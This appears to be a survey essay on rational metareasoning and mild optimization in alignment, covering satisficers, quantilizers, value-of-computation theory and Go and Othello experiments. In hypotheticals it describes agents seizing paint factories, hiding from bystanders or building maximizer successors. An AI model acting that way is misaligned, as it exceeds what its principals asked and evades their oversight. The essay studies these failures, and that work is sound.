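# Rational metareasoning and the regress of optimizing one's own computation

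## Mild action and the choice of what to think about

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, which means choosing what to think about and when to stop thinking and act. AI researchers have worked on it since the late 1960s, mostly to use computing time well. It also bears on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Some alignment researchers want agents that act mildly, settling for a good enough result rather than pursuing the best possible one as conventional designs do. Such an agent still has to decide what to think about, and it may not make that decision mildly.

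Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, uses the example of an agent asked to paint one car pink, where the outcome to avoid is an agent that covers whole galaxies with pink cars. Suppose the agent follows a modest rule of considering plans one at a time and carrying out the first that gives at least a 95 percent chance of a pink car. Driving to a body shop passes. But some part of the agent has to decide which plans to consider and in what order, and suppose this part picks lines of thought so as to score as high as possible. It might start with body shops because thinking about them is quick. Or it might start with the line of thought that has the highest expected payoff, such as a scheme to take over every paint factory in the country. The modest rule would accept that scheme too, because its chance of producing a pink car is well above 95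 percent.

### Thinking as a choice

The choice among body shops, spray guns and factories belongs to the object level, which covers reasoning and choice about actions in the world. Deciding which of these to think about, and for how long, belongs to the metalevel. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) explains the split with a program that plays a board game. The program simulates possible sequences of moves and then plays the move that looks best. Choosing a move is the object-level problem, and choosing which sequences to simulate is the metalevel problem. Older programs explored in a fixed order down to a fixed depth, so they wasted effort on lines that were hopeless or whose outcome was already clear. By fixing the order, the programmer had answered the question "which plans shall I consider?" in advance.

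Hay and colleagues formalize this. The agent's state is the list of results from the computations it has run so far. In each state it can run another computation, which lowers its utility slightly, or stop and act. A metalevel policy is a rule that makes this choice in every state, for example "keep simulating until one move looks clearly better than the rest, then play it". The best policy chooses computations by how much each is expected to improve the final decision, minus the utility lost by running it. When the agent stops, it takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has computed. So in the standard theory the agent maximizes twice, once over computations and once over actions. If a designer replaces the maximization over actions with something milder, the agent still maximizes over computations.

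Cox and Raja point out in *Metareasoning* that the most basic metalevel choice is whether to act or keep reasoning. Their example is a planner that always has a current best plan and must judge whether more planning is worth the delay. They use three levels, with a separate "ground level" for the actions themselves, but the extra level makes no difference to mildness.

The boundary between thinking and acting is less clear in current AI agents than in a chess program. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses the cost-benefit view of computation but does not count every use of a tool as a computation. A tool may return information and also click a button. For the car painter, phoning a body shop to ask the price is partly thinking and partly acting.

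### What counts as mild

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme ways to score higher on it. A mild agent told to paint a car paints it and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. In a survey of open alignment problems, Taylor et al. (2016) describe the aim as getting an AI system to "not try so hard" and to reach its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough. They add that many systems of their day were mild only because they lacked the capability to be anything else, which is not a lasting safeguard.

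Capping an agent's utility limits the value of an outcome but not the effort the agent puts into achieving it. Suppose the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. An agent that is uncertain about the world ranks plans by expected utility, which here is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, the plan's probability of success. It therefore prefers a plan with p = 0.9999 to one with p = 0.999. It can nearly always raise the probability a little further, for example by guarding the garage or adding thousands of spare cars in case the first one burns. Arbital states the general condition that if every prospect has a slightly better one that takes one more unit of energy, the agent has reason to use up all the energy there is. Taylor et al. give a similar example in which an agent told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips uses all its resources to make sure that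 it really made 1,000 and that its sensors work.

Penalizing side effects has a similar problem if the agent minimizes the penalty as hard as it can. Taylor et al. imagine an agent that devotes all its resources to keeping bystanders from noticing it.

A satisficer instead accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, so a car painter with a threshold of 0.95 can choose the body shop at 0.97 without looking for a better option. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people with limited time and computing power decide. The rule does not ensure mild action, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets the 0.95 threshold, and a plan to build a maximizer may meet it too. Arbital's *Other-izing* notes that a satisficer may also mix a good policy with a small chance of a worthless one. With a threshold of 0.95 and a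 policy worth 0.98, the agent could use the worthless policy about 3 percent of the time and still meet the threshold.

The metalevel decides which strategies an agent considers first, and this order matters for satisficers. Taylor et al. observe that satisficing would work fine if the agent came across easy strategies before extreme ones, but it may not. A clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent confidence might first consider making as many as physics allows, and accept that plan.

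Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes the extreme plans improbable. It needs a base distribution, the spread of options the agent would produce without any selection for high scores. For the car painter, this could be the range of things human painters do when a customer asks for a pink car. A quantilizer ranks those options by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1 percent of the things a painter might do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives a guarantee for this design. The expected harm from using the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from using the base distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This is because discarding everything outside the top fraction multiplies the probability of any remaining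 option by at most 1/q, so the expected harm grows by at most the same factor, even if all the harm comes from the remaining options.

That factor can be used to measure how strongly an agent selects among outcomes. Selection strength, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which a choice process raises any outcome's probability relative to the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 applies at most about 6.6 bits. An agent that is certain to choose a plan with a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution applies about 20 bits.

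A mild agent might not stay mild. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice of how to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it will only build agents that think the same way in that respect. A machine that values only paperclips is stable in that value, because any successor it approves will share it. Sources disagree about whether quantilizers are stable. Arbital says a quantilizer would not be "just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximizer, while Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, see no special reason for it to preserve its own algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's view probably explains the difference: a quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximizer if that move is bizarre under its base distribution. The move would be bizarre under a distribution drawn from human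 car painters, who rarely build superintelligent assistants, but a distribution drawn from AI engineers would offer less assurance.

### Why hard search is a worry

Mildness is worth the trouble only because designers usually can't write down exactly what they want. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, optimization amplifies slight differences between the stated goal and the real one, an effect researchers call Goodhart's law. Taylor et al. quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on one mechanism: when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the rest to extreme values, including any that people care about. In the pink car example, paint factories are one such variable, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

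*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A text generator can give three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a slightly wrong scoring rule rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On ordinary output the rule looks sound, because it correctly prefers the first common answer to the second. But a maximizer picks the third answer, which is the rarest and the worst, because the rule rates it highest. Running quantilizers of different strictness on the same numbers shows what happens between ordinary sampling and full maximization.

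| Top fraction q | Selection strength (bits) | Average measured score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.02 (same as maximizing) | 5.6 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The measured score rises with each row of the table. True acceptability rises with the first increase in selection, then falls well below its starting value. The numbers are invented, and others would move the peak or remove it, but they show why testing only mild selection can mislead. Someone who tried only the first two rows would conclude that more selection is better. Demski and Garrabrant make the same complaint about q itself, that adjusting it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a possibly sudden failure.

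How far the worry applies depends on how the score is produced. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), researchers tuned the software around language-model agents on simulated household tasks, using a program that checked exactly whether each task had succeeded. The gains came from sensible rules, such as not repeating dead-end actions, and carried over to types of task held back from the tuning. An exact check rules out false successes, but it doesn't cover what the task leaves out. A perfect detector of pink cars would still pass the factory scheme. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that even a perfect specification would not help, because errors in training keep a system from adopting exactly the goal its developers specify. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization set in advance, since nobody can identify beforehand the point at which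 stronger optimization starts to fail. This supports caution about strong optimization in general, but it leaves open how to impose such a limit on an agent that also directs its own thinking.

### The two questions

If an agent acts mildly but maximizes when choosing which computations to run, does that choice reintroduce strong optimization? Can a designer make this choice mild too, without needing an endless series of choices about how to choose?

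The worry that an agent may maximize in its thinking as well as its actions comes from alignment theory. According to Arbital, many steps in cognition could as easily take the highest-ranking solution as a random high-ranking one, so maximizing can enter an agent far from the rule that picks its actions. However, thinking takes time and energy, and an agent that accounts for this may do best by stopping early. Two of the makeshift forms of mildness that Taylor et al. list also limit computation: engineers stop training a model before it fits its data too closely, and game designers restrict how deep a computer opponent can search so that people can enjoy playing it.

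The regress is older and comes from decision theory, economics and AI planning. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) explain that it starts when an agent with limited resources has to decide how to use them, because making that decision also uses resources. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) concludes that an agent can reach optimality at one level only with a great deal of computation one level up, so perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none. Work in this tradition mostly treats the regress as a matter of efficiency, but it can also undermine mildness. Suppose the designer turns the car painter's metalevel into a satisficer that accepts any line of thought above some threshold. Something must set the threshold, and if the agent sets it by maximizing, the maximization has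 only moved up a level.

Little has been written on the two questions together. The closest work is *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post that proposes making an agent milder by penalizing it for its own thinking. The post describes its arguments as rough and exploratory, and mentions the infinite regress only once, in a list of complications. A related post, *evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*, examines one metalevel skill, "stepping back" from an approach that no longer looks promising. It discusses the fear that an AI system that learns to step back in general will also step back from its instructions, re-examine its values and lose a safe disposition. The post considers this reasoning fragile and offers humans as a counterexample, since people are competent at dropping a bad proof technique but notoriously poor at reconsidering their priorities.

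## How rational metareasoning values a computation

The danger in maximizing over computations depends on what the agent maximizes when it chooses what to think about. In rational metareasoning, the standard theory of that choice, the agent maximizes the expected improvement in its final decision minus the utility lost by computing.

The theory grew out of work on the value of information. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision maker should pay to learn a fact before choosing, and two years later James Matheson extended the idea to the effort of analysis itself. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea in 1968, as a way to control search in chess. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) also credit Good with an earlier distinction between Type I rationality, which obeys the axioms of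 decision theory regardless of the time and effort reasoning takes, and Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account.

Horvitz and his colleagues applied the idea to urgent medical decisions. In the same years, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley applied it to game-playing programs, treating each step of a search as a decision like any other. Their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*, and a journal article of the same year set out the general theory that most later work builds on.

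### The value of one more step

Suppose an agent can take action A, which is worth 10, or action B, which is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. B's expected value is 9, so an agent that has to act now takes A and gets 10. If the agent can find out what B is worth before choosing, it takes B when B is worth 14 and A when B is worth 4. Its expected result is then 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, which is 2 more than it gets by acting now, so finding out is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.

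The general formula needs one piece of notation. Let b stand for the agent's current beliefs and U(b) for the expected value of the action that looks best under those beliefs. A computation c will change the beliefs to some b′, which the agent can't predict exactly, so it averages over the possible results:

one-step value of c = average of U(b′) − U(b) − cost of c

In the example, this is 12 − 10 − cost. The agent runs the available computation with the highest value and stops when none has a value above zero.

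A computation has no value in this sense unless it might change what the agent does. If B were worth either 9.5 or 8.5, its expected value would still be 9, but the agent would gain nothing by finding out which, because A would be better either way. If B were worth either 24 or −6, its expected value would again be 9, but finding out which would have an expected gain of 0.5 × (24 − 10) = 7, because the agent would take B if it were worth 24 and A if B were worth −6.

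*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, written around 1990) gives the continuous form of this calculation for a move that is not the current favorite. If the favorite is worth α and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's value after the computation, the expected gain is the integral of p(x)(x − α) over all x above α. Because values below α add nothing, thinking about the other move is worth most when it has a chance, even a small one, of turning out far better than the favorite. The gain from thinking about the favorite itself comes from the chance of discovering that it is worse than the runner-up.

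Horvitz and his colleagues describe a case in which taking longer to think can do harm. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and an automated assistant has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody treats her, she may go into cardiac arrest. If she isn't and is ventilated anyway, she may spend a long time in hospital being weaned off the machine, at risk of pneumonia. There is some probability of failure, p\*, at which the two choices are equally good. The assistant can keep refining its estimate of the probability that she is in failure, but this helps only if it might move the estimate across p\*. If p\* were 0.3 and the current estimate 0.05, with little chance of a large revision, the assistant should make its recommendation.

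In their model, the benefit of treating respiratory failure shrinks with delay until treatment is worth no more than doing nothing, while delay does no harm to a patient who doesn't need the ventilator. The loss from a minute's delay therefore depends on what the assistant recommends and on whether the patient is really ill. Most of the theory assumes more simply that the loss depends only on the length of the delay, whichever action follows. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, notes that they make this assumption. It lets the agent subtract a single number for each computation, as in the A and B example, but it suits a timed board game better than an emergency ward.

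### When one step is not enough

The one-step formula treats every computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts. Russell and Wefald called this the single-step assumption, and it fails if we change the example slightly. Let A still be worth 10, but let B be worth 14 if two unknown bits agree and 4 if they differ. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and checking a bit lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5.

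Suppose the agent checks one bit. Whether it finds a 0 or a 1, the other bit is still equally likely to match or not, so B is still worth 9 on average and A still looks better. The first check can't change the decision, so its one-step value is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. An agent that follows the one-step rule therefore checks nothing, takes A and gets 10. Yet checking both bits would raise the expected result from 10 to 12, or 11 after subtracting 0.5 for each check.

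The full formula corrects this by assuming that the agent keeps thinking as well as it can after the first computation. Let V(b) be the best expected result the agent can get from beliefs b, after a deduction for any further thinking. V(b) is the larger of U(b), which the agent gets by stopping now, and the best expected result, after that deduction, of running some computation and continuing from the new beliefs.

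V(b) = the larger of U(b) and [average of V(b′) − cost of c], for the best c

full value of c = average of V(b′) − cost of c − U(b)

The calculation starts with the last check and works backwards. Once the agent knows one bit, checking the other raises the expected result from 10 to 12 and costs 0.5, so V is 11.5. The first check is worth making because the second can follow it. It costs 0.5 and leads to a state worth 11.5, so its full value before the agent knows either bit is 11.5 − 0.5 − 10 = 1.

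*Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Gul and colleagues, gives a less artificial example. An emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, and can run slow computer simulations of its effect on each city. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20. The manager initially assigns each city a 10 percent probability of serious damage. Not evacuating a city therefore has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so evacuating is better.

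In their model, one simulation that shows no serious damage lowers the probability to 5 percent. The expected cost of staying is then 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as evacuating, so the manager gains nothing. A simulation that shows damage only confirms the decision to evacuate. A single simulation is therefore worth zero. A second harmless result lowers the probability to about 3.3 percent and the expected cost of staying to 0.67, which saves 0.33. The probability of two harmless results is about 0.86, so two simulations are worth about 0.29 even though one is worth nothing. A manager who used the one-step rule would evacuate every city without running any simulations.

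Callaway and colleagues note that the one-step rule still gives the best policy when each computation improves the decision less than the one before it. The rule goes wrong when thinking helps only after several steps, as with a proof that is useless until its last line.

### Thinking as a decision process

The backward calculation is a standard method for Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of a series of choices under uncertainty. Such a process has states, actions that move the agent from one state to another with known probabilities, and a reward for each move. Hay and colleagues modeled metareasoning as a Markov decision process in which nothing happens in the outside world until the last step.

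| Part of the process | At the metalevel | In the two-bit example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's beliefs, given the results so far | Which bits the agent has checked and what it found |
| Action | Run a computation, or stop | Check a bit, or stop |
| Transition | The probability of each possible result | Each bit is 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 |
| Reward for computing | Minus the cost of the computation | −0.5 |
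| Reward for stopping | Expected utility of the action that looks best | 14 if the agent knows that the bits agree, otherwise 10 |

If every computation reduces utility by the same amount c, the value of a metalevel policy is the expected utility of the action it ends with, minus c times the expected number of computations.

This formulation also distinguishes metareasoning from the similar bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. Every pull of a bad machine loses money, so good strategies tend to avoid machines that look bad. A program that simulates a bad move uses only computing time, and no more than it would for a good move. It should therefore be more willing to examine moves that look bad. It also needs a rule for when to stop, which bandit strategies lack. Hay and colleagues point out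 that the leading Go programs of the time nevertheless used a bandit method to decide which moves to simulate.

Another difference is that the value of thinking about one option depends on the other options. Hay and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Finding out the value of either uncertain action subtracts 0.2 from the payoff.

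If the known action is worth 0, the second action has the highest average value, 1. Even its bad outcome of 0.25 is better than the alternatives, so checking it can't change the choice, while checking the first action gains 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25 before the cost. If the known action is worth 1 instead, the agent can fall back on it when the second action turns out badly. Checking the second action then gains 0.5 × (1.75 − 1) = 0.375, while checking the first still gains 0.25. The agent should now check the second action first, although nothing about the two uncertain actions has changed, and the same switch occurs when the agent plans further checks. An agent therefore can't rate each line of thought once and then follow that ranking.

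Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information here means knowing exactly what every action is worth. In the two-bit example, perfect information is worth 2 and each check has a cost of 0.5, so the agent makes at most four checks on average (in fact it makes two). If each check had a cost of 0.001, the bound would be 2,000.

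That bound applies to the average, and in some problems a single run has no fixed limit. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal chance. Each simulated success of the second action doubles the odds that it is the better kind, and each simulated failure halves them. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy is to keep simulating while the numbers of successes and failures are equal or differ by one. If successes and failures keep alternating, the run can last any number of steps, though long runs are exponentially unlikely. So even for an agent that reasons perfectly about its own thinking, bad luck can make the total penalty exceed what the decision was worth. The agent was still right to continue at each step, because it could not recover the penalties already incurred.

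Other problems do have a firm limit. If one action has a known success rate and the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely for the other, the optimal policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, or 247 when c = 0.001. Hay and colleagues proved this using the one-step rule. An agent that follows this rule may stop too early, but it never continues when the optimal policy would stop.

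### Othello and Go

Solving a metalevel process exactly is impractical for all but small problems, so working programs use approximations. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tested the one-step rule in Othello against alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that can't affect the result. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so they differed only in which positions they examined. Russell and Wefald report that their program soundly beat alpha-beta while examining significantly fewer positions. An earlier version had only appeared to rival alpha-beta the previous year, according to the abstract reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Eric Wefald*.

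The program played well with the one-step rule, even though the same paper shows that the single-step assumption doesn't hold in general. Part of its advantage came from recognizing irrelevant positions, where no change in the estimated value could alter which move looks best. Examining such a position has a value of exactly zero. Alpha-beta also skips some useless branches, but it still searches to its full depth when the choice of move is already clear.

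Russell's follow-up paper reports results for a refined program that could examine replies to a move one at a time, whereas the original had to examine them all at once. Against alpha-beta looking two moves ahead, each program won eight games, and Russell's examined 9,280 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. Against alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, his program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions to 4,640,323, about one-sixtieth as many. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better. Russell had also adjusted the assumed penalty for time so that his program would play at least as well as its opponent, so the useful result is the reduction in positions examined. His counts exclude the time his program spent choosing which position to examine next.

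Hay and colleagues tested a less shortsighted approximation called the blinkered policy. It can plan any number of computations ahead, as long as they all concern the same action. This handles the tornado case, where two simulations of one city are worth more than twice as much as one. It would fail if studying either of two actions were useful only when the agent studied both.

Their first test used 25 actions with unknown success rates and a wide range of penalties for each computation, with 1,000 trials. They scored each policy by how far its chosen action fell short of the best one, plus the total penalty for its computations. The blinkered policy did significantly better than the others. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank. It soon reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice, and it then stopped simulating, however small the penalty was. UCB1,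 the bandit method behind many Go programs, did worse than the blinkered policy even after the researchers gave it a good stopping rule.

They then modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose its simulations by their estimated value. They changed only the choice among immediate moves and kept the program's bandit method deeper in the search, because the theory did not yet cover how to value simulations there. The modified program also stopped early when no simulation seemed worth running, and saved the unused ones for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against the original. The advantage was largest at intermediate budgets. With few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with many, the saved ones were of little use later. The researchers chose the stopping threshold by trying several values against this same opponent,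 so the 64 percent may somewhat overstate the method's advantage.

### Learning what to think about

Callaway and colleagues had a program learn an approximate value of computation from practice. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, rests on the fact that the benefit of thinking lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, thinking optimally is worth at least as much as running one computation and stopping, and no more than perfect information. Both bounds here leave out costs. The method estimates the full value as a weighted mixture:

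estimated value = w₁ × one-step gain + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant part of the problem − w₄ × cost

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth lies between 1 and the largest number of computations allowed, since one computation may commit the agent to several more. The program tests different weights on practice problems and keeps those that give the best average result after subtracting a penalty for computation.

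The two-bit example shows why the mixture can work. The one-step gain from the first check is 0, but perfect information is worth 2. With all the weight on perfect information and a cost weight of 2, the estimate is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the correct full value. After one check the estimate is still positive, so the agent checks the other bit. After both checks the agent has nothing left to learn, so the estimate turns negative and the agent stops.

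The researchers tried the method on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, a program had to predict which of two outcomes would happen and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence. Its reward was 1 for a correct prediction and -1 for a wrong one, minus a fixed amount for each piece of evidence. The learned policy came within 5.2 percent of the optimal policy for every amount tested. It beat the one-step rule by 20 percent on average where the optimal policy used more than one piece of evidence.

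A separate analysis of this task found that the best weights depend on the cost of computation. At a cost of 0.1 per step, the one-step gain minus the cost matched the true value of a computation exactly. At 0.001 per step, the best fit gave more weight to perfect information than to the one-step gain, and it multiplied the cost by 4.5. An agent can therefore safely judge each computation by its immediate payoff when the cost is high, but it has to consider the computations that could follow when the cost is low.

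In one of the other two tasks, a program chose among two to five options with unknown success rates. In the other, it planned a route through a branching tree whose rewards it could uncover one at a time for a fee. The table gives average results after subtracting the cost of computation. The planning figures are per step of the route.

| Metalevel policy | Choosing among options | Planning a route |
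|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for the larger trees |
| Learned (Callaway and colleagues) | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered (Hay and colleagues) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning method | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Think as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

Thinking as much as possible did far worse than any other policy, because these scores subtract a penalty for every computation. The blinkered policy did slightly better than the learned one at choosing among options, as might be expected when each computation concerns a single option. The learned policy did better at planning, where one reward can affect several routes, even though the researchers had adapted the blinkered policy to trees. On the two smallest tree sizes, where they could calculate the optimum, the learned policy reached 98.4 percent of it.

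The deep Q-network had to learn which features of a situation make a computation valuable, and it performed worse than the one-step rule after more than 200,000 training episodes. The learned policy needed fewer than a fifth as many episodes. Most of its advantage probably came from the theory built into the formula, which left only a few weights to learn.

All of these scores ignore the time spent choosing computations, but the tornado scenario includes it. The manager has 24 hours, 10 or 30 cities to consider, and simulations that take between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. Choosing the next simulation took about 1 millisecond for 10 cities and 3 milliseconds for 30. Even at a deliberately pessimistic 3.6 seconds per choice, metareasoning left the manager time for at most one fewer simulation. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly across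 the cities at every simulation length tested, and the benefit was larger with 30 cities. These conditions favor metareasoning, since each simulation takes far longer than choosing it and the training happens in advance. The method also assumes that the program has an exact model of how its own computations work. In a less tidy setting, the program would have to learn that model.

### The same utility at both levels

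Russell and Wefald defined the value of a search step as a real utility. They rejected substitutes such as improved accuracy of an estimate, which they called quasi-utilities. As Russell describes it, the resulting program keeps running the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost until none is worth running, then makes the move with the highest expected value. The benefit of a computation is an increase in the same expected value that the program maximizes when it chooses a move.

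In the other versions of the theory, too, the metalevel has no separate goal, such as curiosity or accuracy. It uses the object level's utility and adds only a penalty for computation. In the ventilator case, the assistant maximizes an overall utility that combines the patient's outcome with the loss caused by delay. Hay and colleagues set the metalevel's final reward equal to the expected utility of the action that looks best. Callaway and colleagues choose the weights of their learned metalevel policy to maximize the same measure.

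The agent values a computation using its own estimate of utility. If a designer has left something out of the stated utility, the omission affects which computations the agent chooses as well as which actions it takes. An agent that wrongly believes B might be worth 24 will spend computation investigating B.

Changing how the agent picks its actions doesn't by itself change what the metalevel maximizes. In the A and B example, suppose a satisficer accepts any action with an expected value of at least 9 and tosses a coin if both qualify. Without further thought, it tosses a coin between A at 10 and B at 9, for an average of 9.5. If it first finds out what B is worth, half the time B is worth 14 and it tosses a coin, for an average of 12, and half the time it rejects B and takes A for 10. The overall average is 11, a gain of 1.5. A metalevel that maximizes expected utility will therefore run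 the computation whenever the time and other resources it uses lower utility by less than 1.5, even though the satisficer would have accepted either action without it.

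## The view that costly thinking makes a maximizer mild

If thinking carries a large enough penalty, an agent that maximizes the value of computation stops early and acts on a good plan, even though it would probably find a better one by thinking longer. An agent could therefore maximize when choosing both its computations and its actions and still act mildly, and a designer could control how mildly by setting the penalty.

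### Settling for enough in order to do best

Philosophers have made a similar argument about people. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes a local optimum, where one part of a person's life goes as well as possible, from a global optimum, where the person's whole life does. Someone who hunts for a house for years may find a slightly better one, but the hunt takes time from everything else. A person who wants the best life overall will therefore limit the search to a month, say, or take the first house that is good enough. Schmidtz mentions an acquaintance who resolved to buy the first house that had 85 percent of the features he wanted, and who bought the first one he looked at because it met that standard.

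In Schmidtz's account, a satisficer and a careful optimizer may stop searching at the same house, the satisficer because it is good enough and the optimizer because she expects that further searching won't be worth the effort. To judge this, she needs some idea of how likely a better house is and how much better it would be, and getting that information also takes effort. Schmidtz points out that working out the ideal moment to stop looking for a better toothpaste can waste more effort than a better toothpaste is worth. So even a person who cares only about the global optimum will often use a rough threshold.

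How often satisficing does better than optimizing depends on what the decision maker knows. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, concludes that optimizing sets the standard when a decision maker knows every option, every outcome and the probabilities. When nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or when there are too many to search (chess has about 10^120 possible games), satisficing can do better than more complex methods. An AI agent with an open-ended task usually faces one of these conditions, which helps the case for mildness but doesn't show how high the agent's threshold will be.

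A satisficer's threshold can be very high. Schmidtz separates satisficing, which concerns when to stop searching, from moderation, which concerns how much one wants. Someone who will settle only for being a millionaire by thirty is a satisficer but not moderate. Byron's example in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2004 collection of essays on satisficing, makes the point more sharply than he intends. A gambler at a racetrack would be satisfied to win more than $100, or to lose his $10 stake, since he would at least have had a chance of a big win. He would not be satisfied to go home without betting, or to collect $50. Herbert Simon's original rule tells him to choose an option whose every outcome is satisfactory, and the only such option is a bet on the long shot, which has a 4 percent chance of winning.

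Some philosophers think that settling for less can be rational even when doing better would require no sacrifice. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, describes an office worker who turns down a free snack he would enjoy because he is fine as he is, and a fairy-tale hero who uses his one wish to ask only for enough money to live comfortably. An AI agent with this attitude would stay mild however little compute thinking took. Byron explains why many philosophers resist the idea. If a person has a bottle of Zinfandel and one of Shiraz and prefers the Zinfandel, that preference already reflects all her reasons for choosing, so it is hard to see what could justify opening the Shiraz. A defender of Slote can reply that rationality, like morality on many views, sets a minimum standard and doesn't always require the best.

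Henden (2006) takes a middle position in *Is Genuine Satisficing Rational?*. He argues that it is always irrational to pass over a particular option one knows to be better, but that it may be permissible to settle when one knows only that some better option exists. Most of the other contributors to the debate side with Schmidtz. According to Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of Byron's collection, four of the collection's contributors hold that satisficing can be rational only for the sake of a global optimum. *We Are Optimizers* quotes another reviewer, who writes that the weaker claim, that settling can serve a larger plan, is "universally acknowledged to be true".

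If settling is rational only as part of a larger plan, it stops being rational when the savings disappear. *We Are Optimizers* shows that a small change can be enough. In its example, a traveler decides to stay on the Italian Riviera, although she would be happier in Rome. Suppose she has seven days left, a day on the Riviera is worth 10, and a day in Rome is worth 12. The journey takes one day, and the hassle subtracts 2. Staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70 and going is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, so she loses nothing by staying. If the hassle subtracted only 1, going would be worth 71, and an optimizer would go to Rome.

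Schmidtz accepts this consequence. If a seller has two firm offers for her house, at $200,000 and $210,000, and both are satisfactory, he sees no reason to take the lower one. Settling makes sense only if she would still have to search for a better offer. Likewise, the pink-car agent might choose the body shop to save computation, but if it had already evaluated the paint-factory scheme and rated it higher, it would choose the scheme.

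Schmidtz also discusses an example from the philosopher John Pollock in which the search never becomes more burdensome. An immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always worth waiting one more day to drink it. This has the same structure as Arbital's case of an agent that can always improve its prospects with one more unit of energy. Schmidtz's solution is to pick a day, perhaps New Year's Eve, because drinking the wine at some point is better than waiting forever. No particular day is best, so the immortal has to set his own limit. A penalty for each day of waiting would set one for him, provided that the daily improvement eventually fell below the penalty.

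### The ticket machine

In June 2022 Megan Kinniment applied this reasoning to AI agents in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. An embedded agent is one whose thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip. Its utility function can therefore subtract a penalty for its own computation. Kinniment illustrates the effect with a machine that sells tickets, each carrying a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many tickets as she likes and cash in the best one for a payoff equal to its number.

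Suppose each ticket costs c and the best one so far is worth x. The next ticket beats x with probability 1 − x. When it does, it is better by (1 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore

(1 − x) × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2

The player should keep buying while this is greater than c, and so should stop once x reaches 1 − √(2c). Looking one ticket ahead is enough because x never falls, so each further ticket is never worth more than the one before. If c is above 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying.

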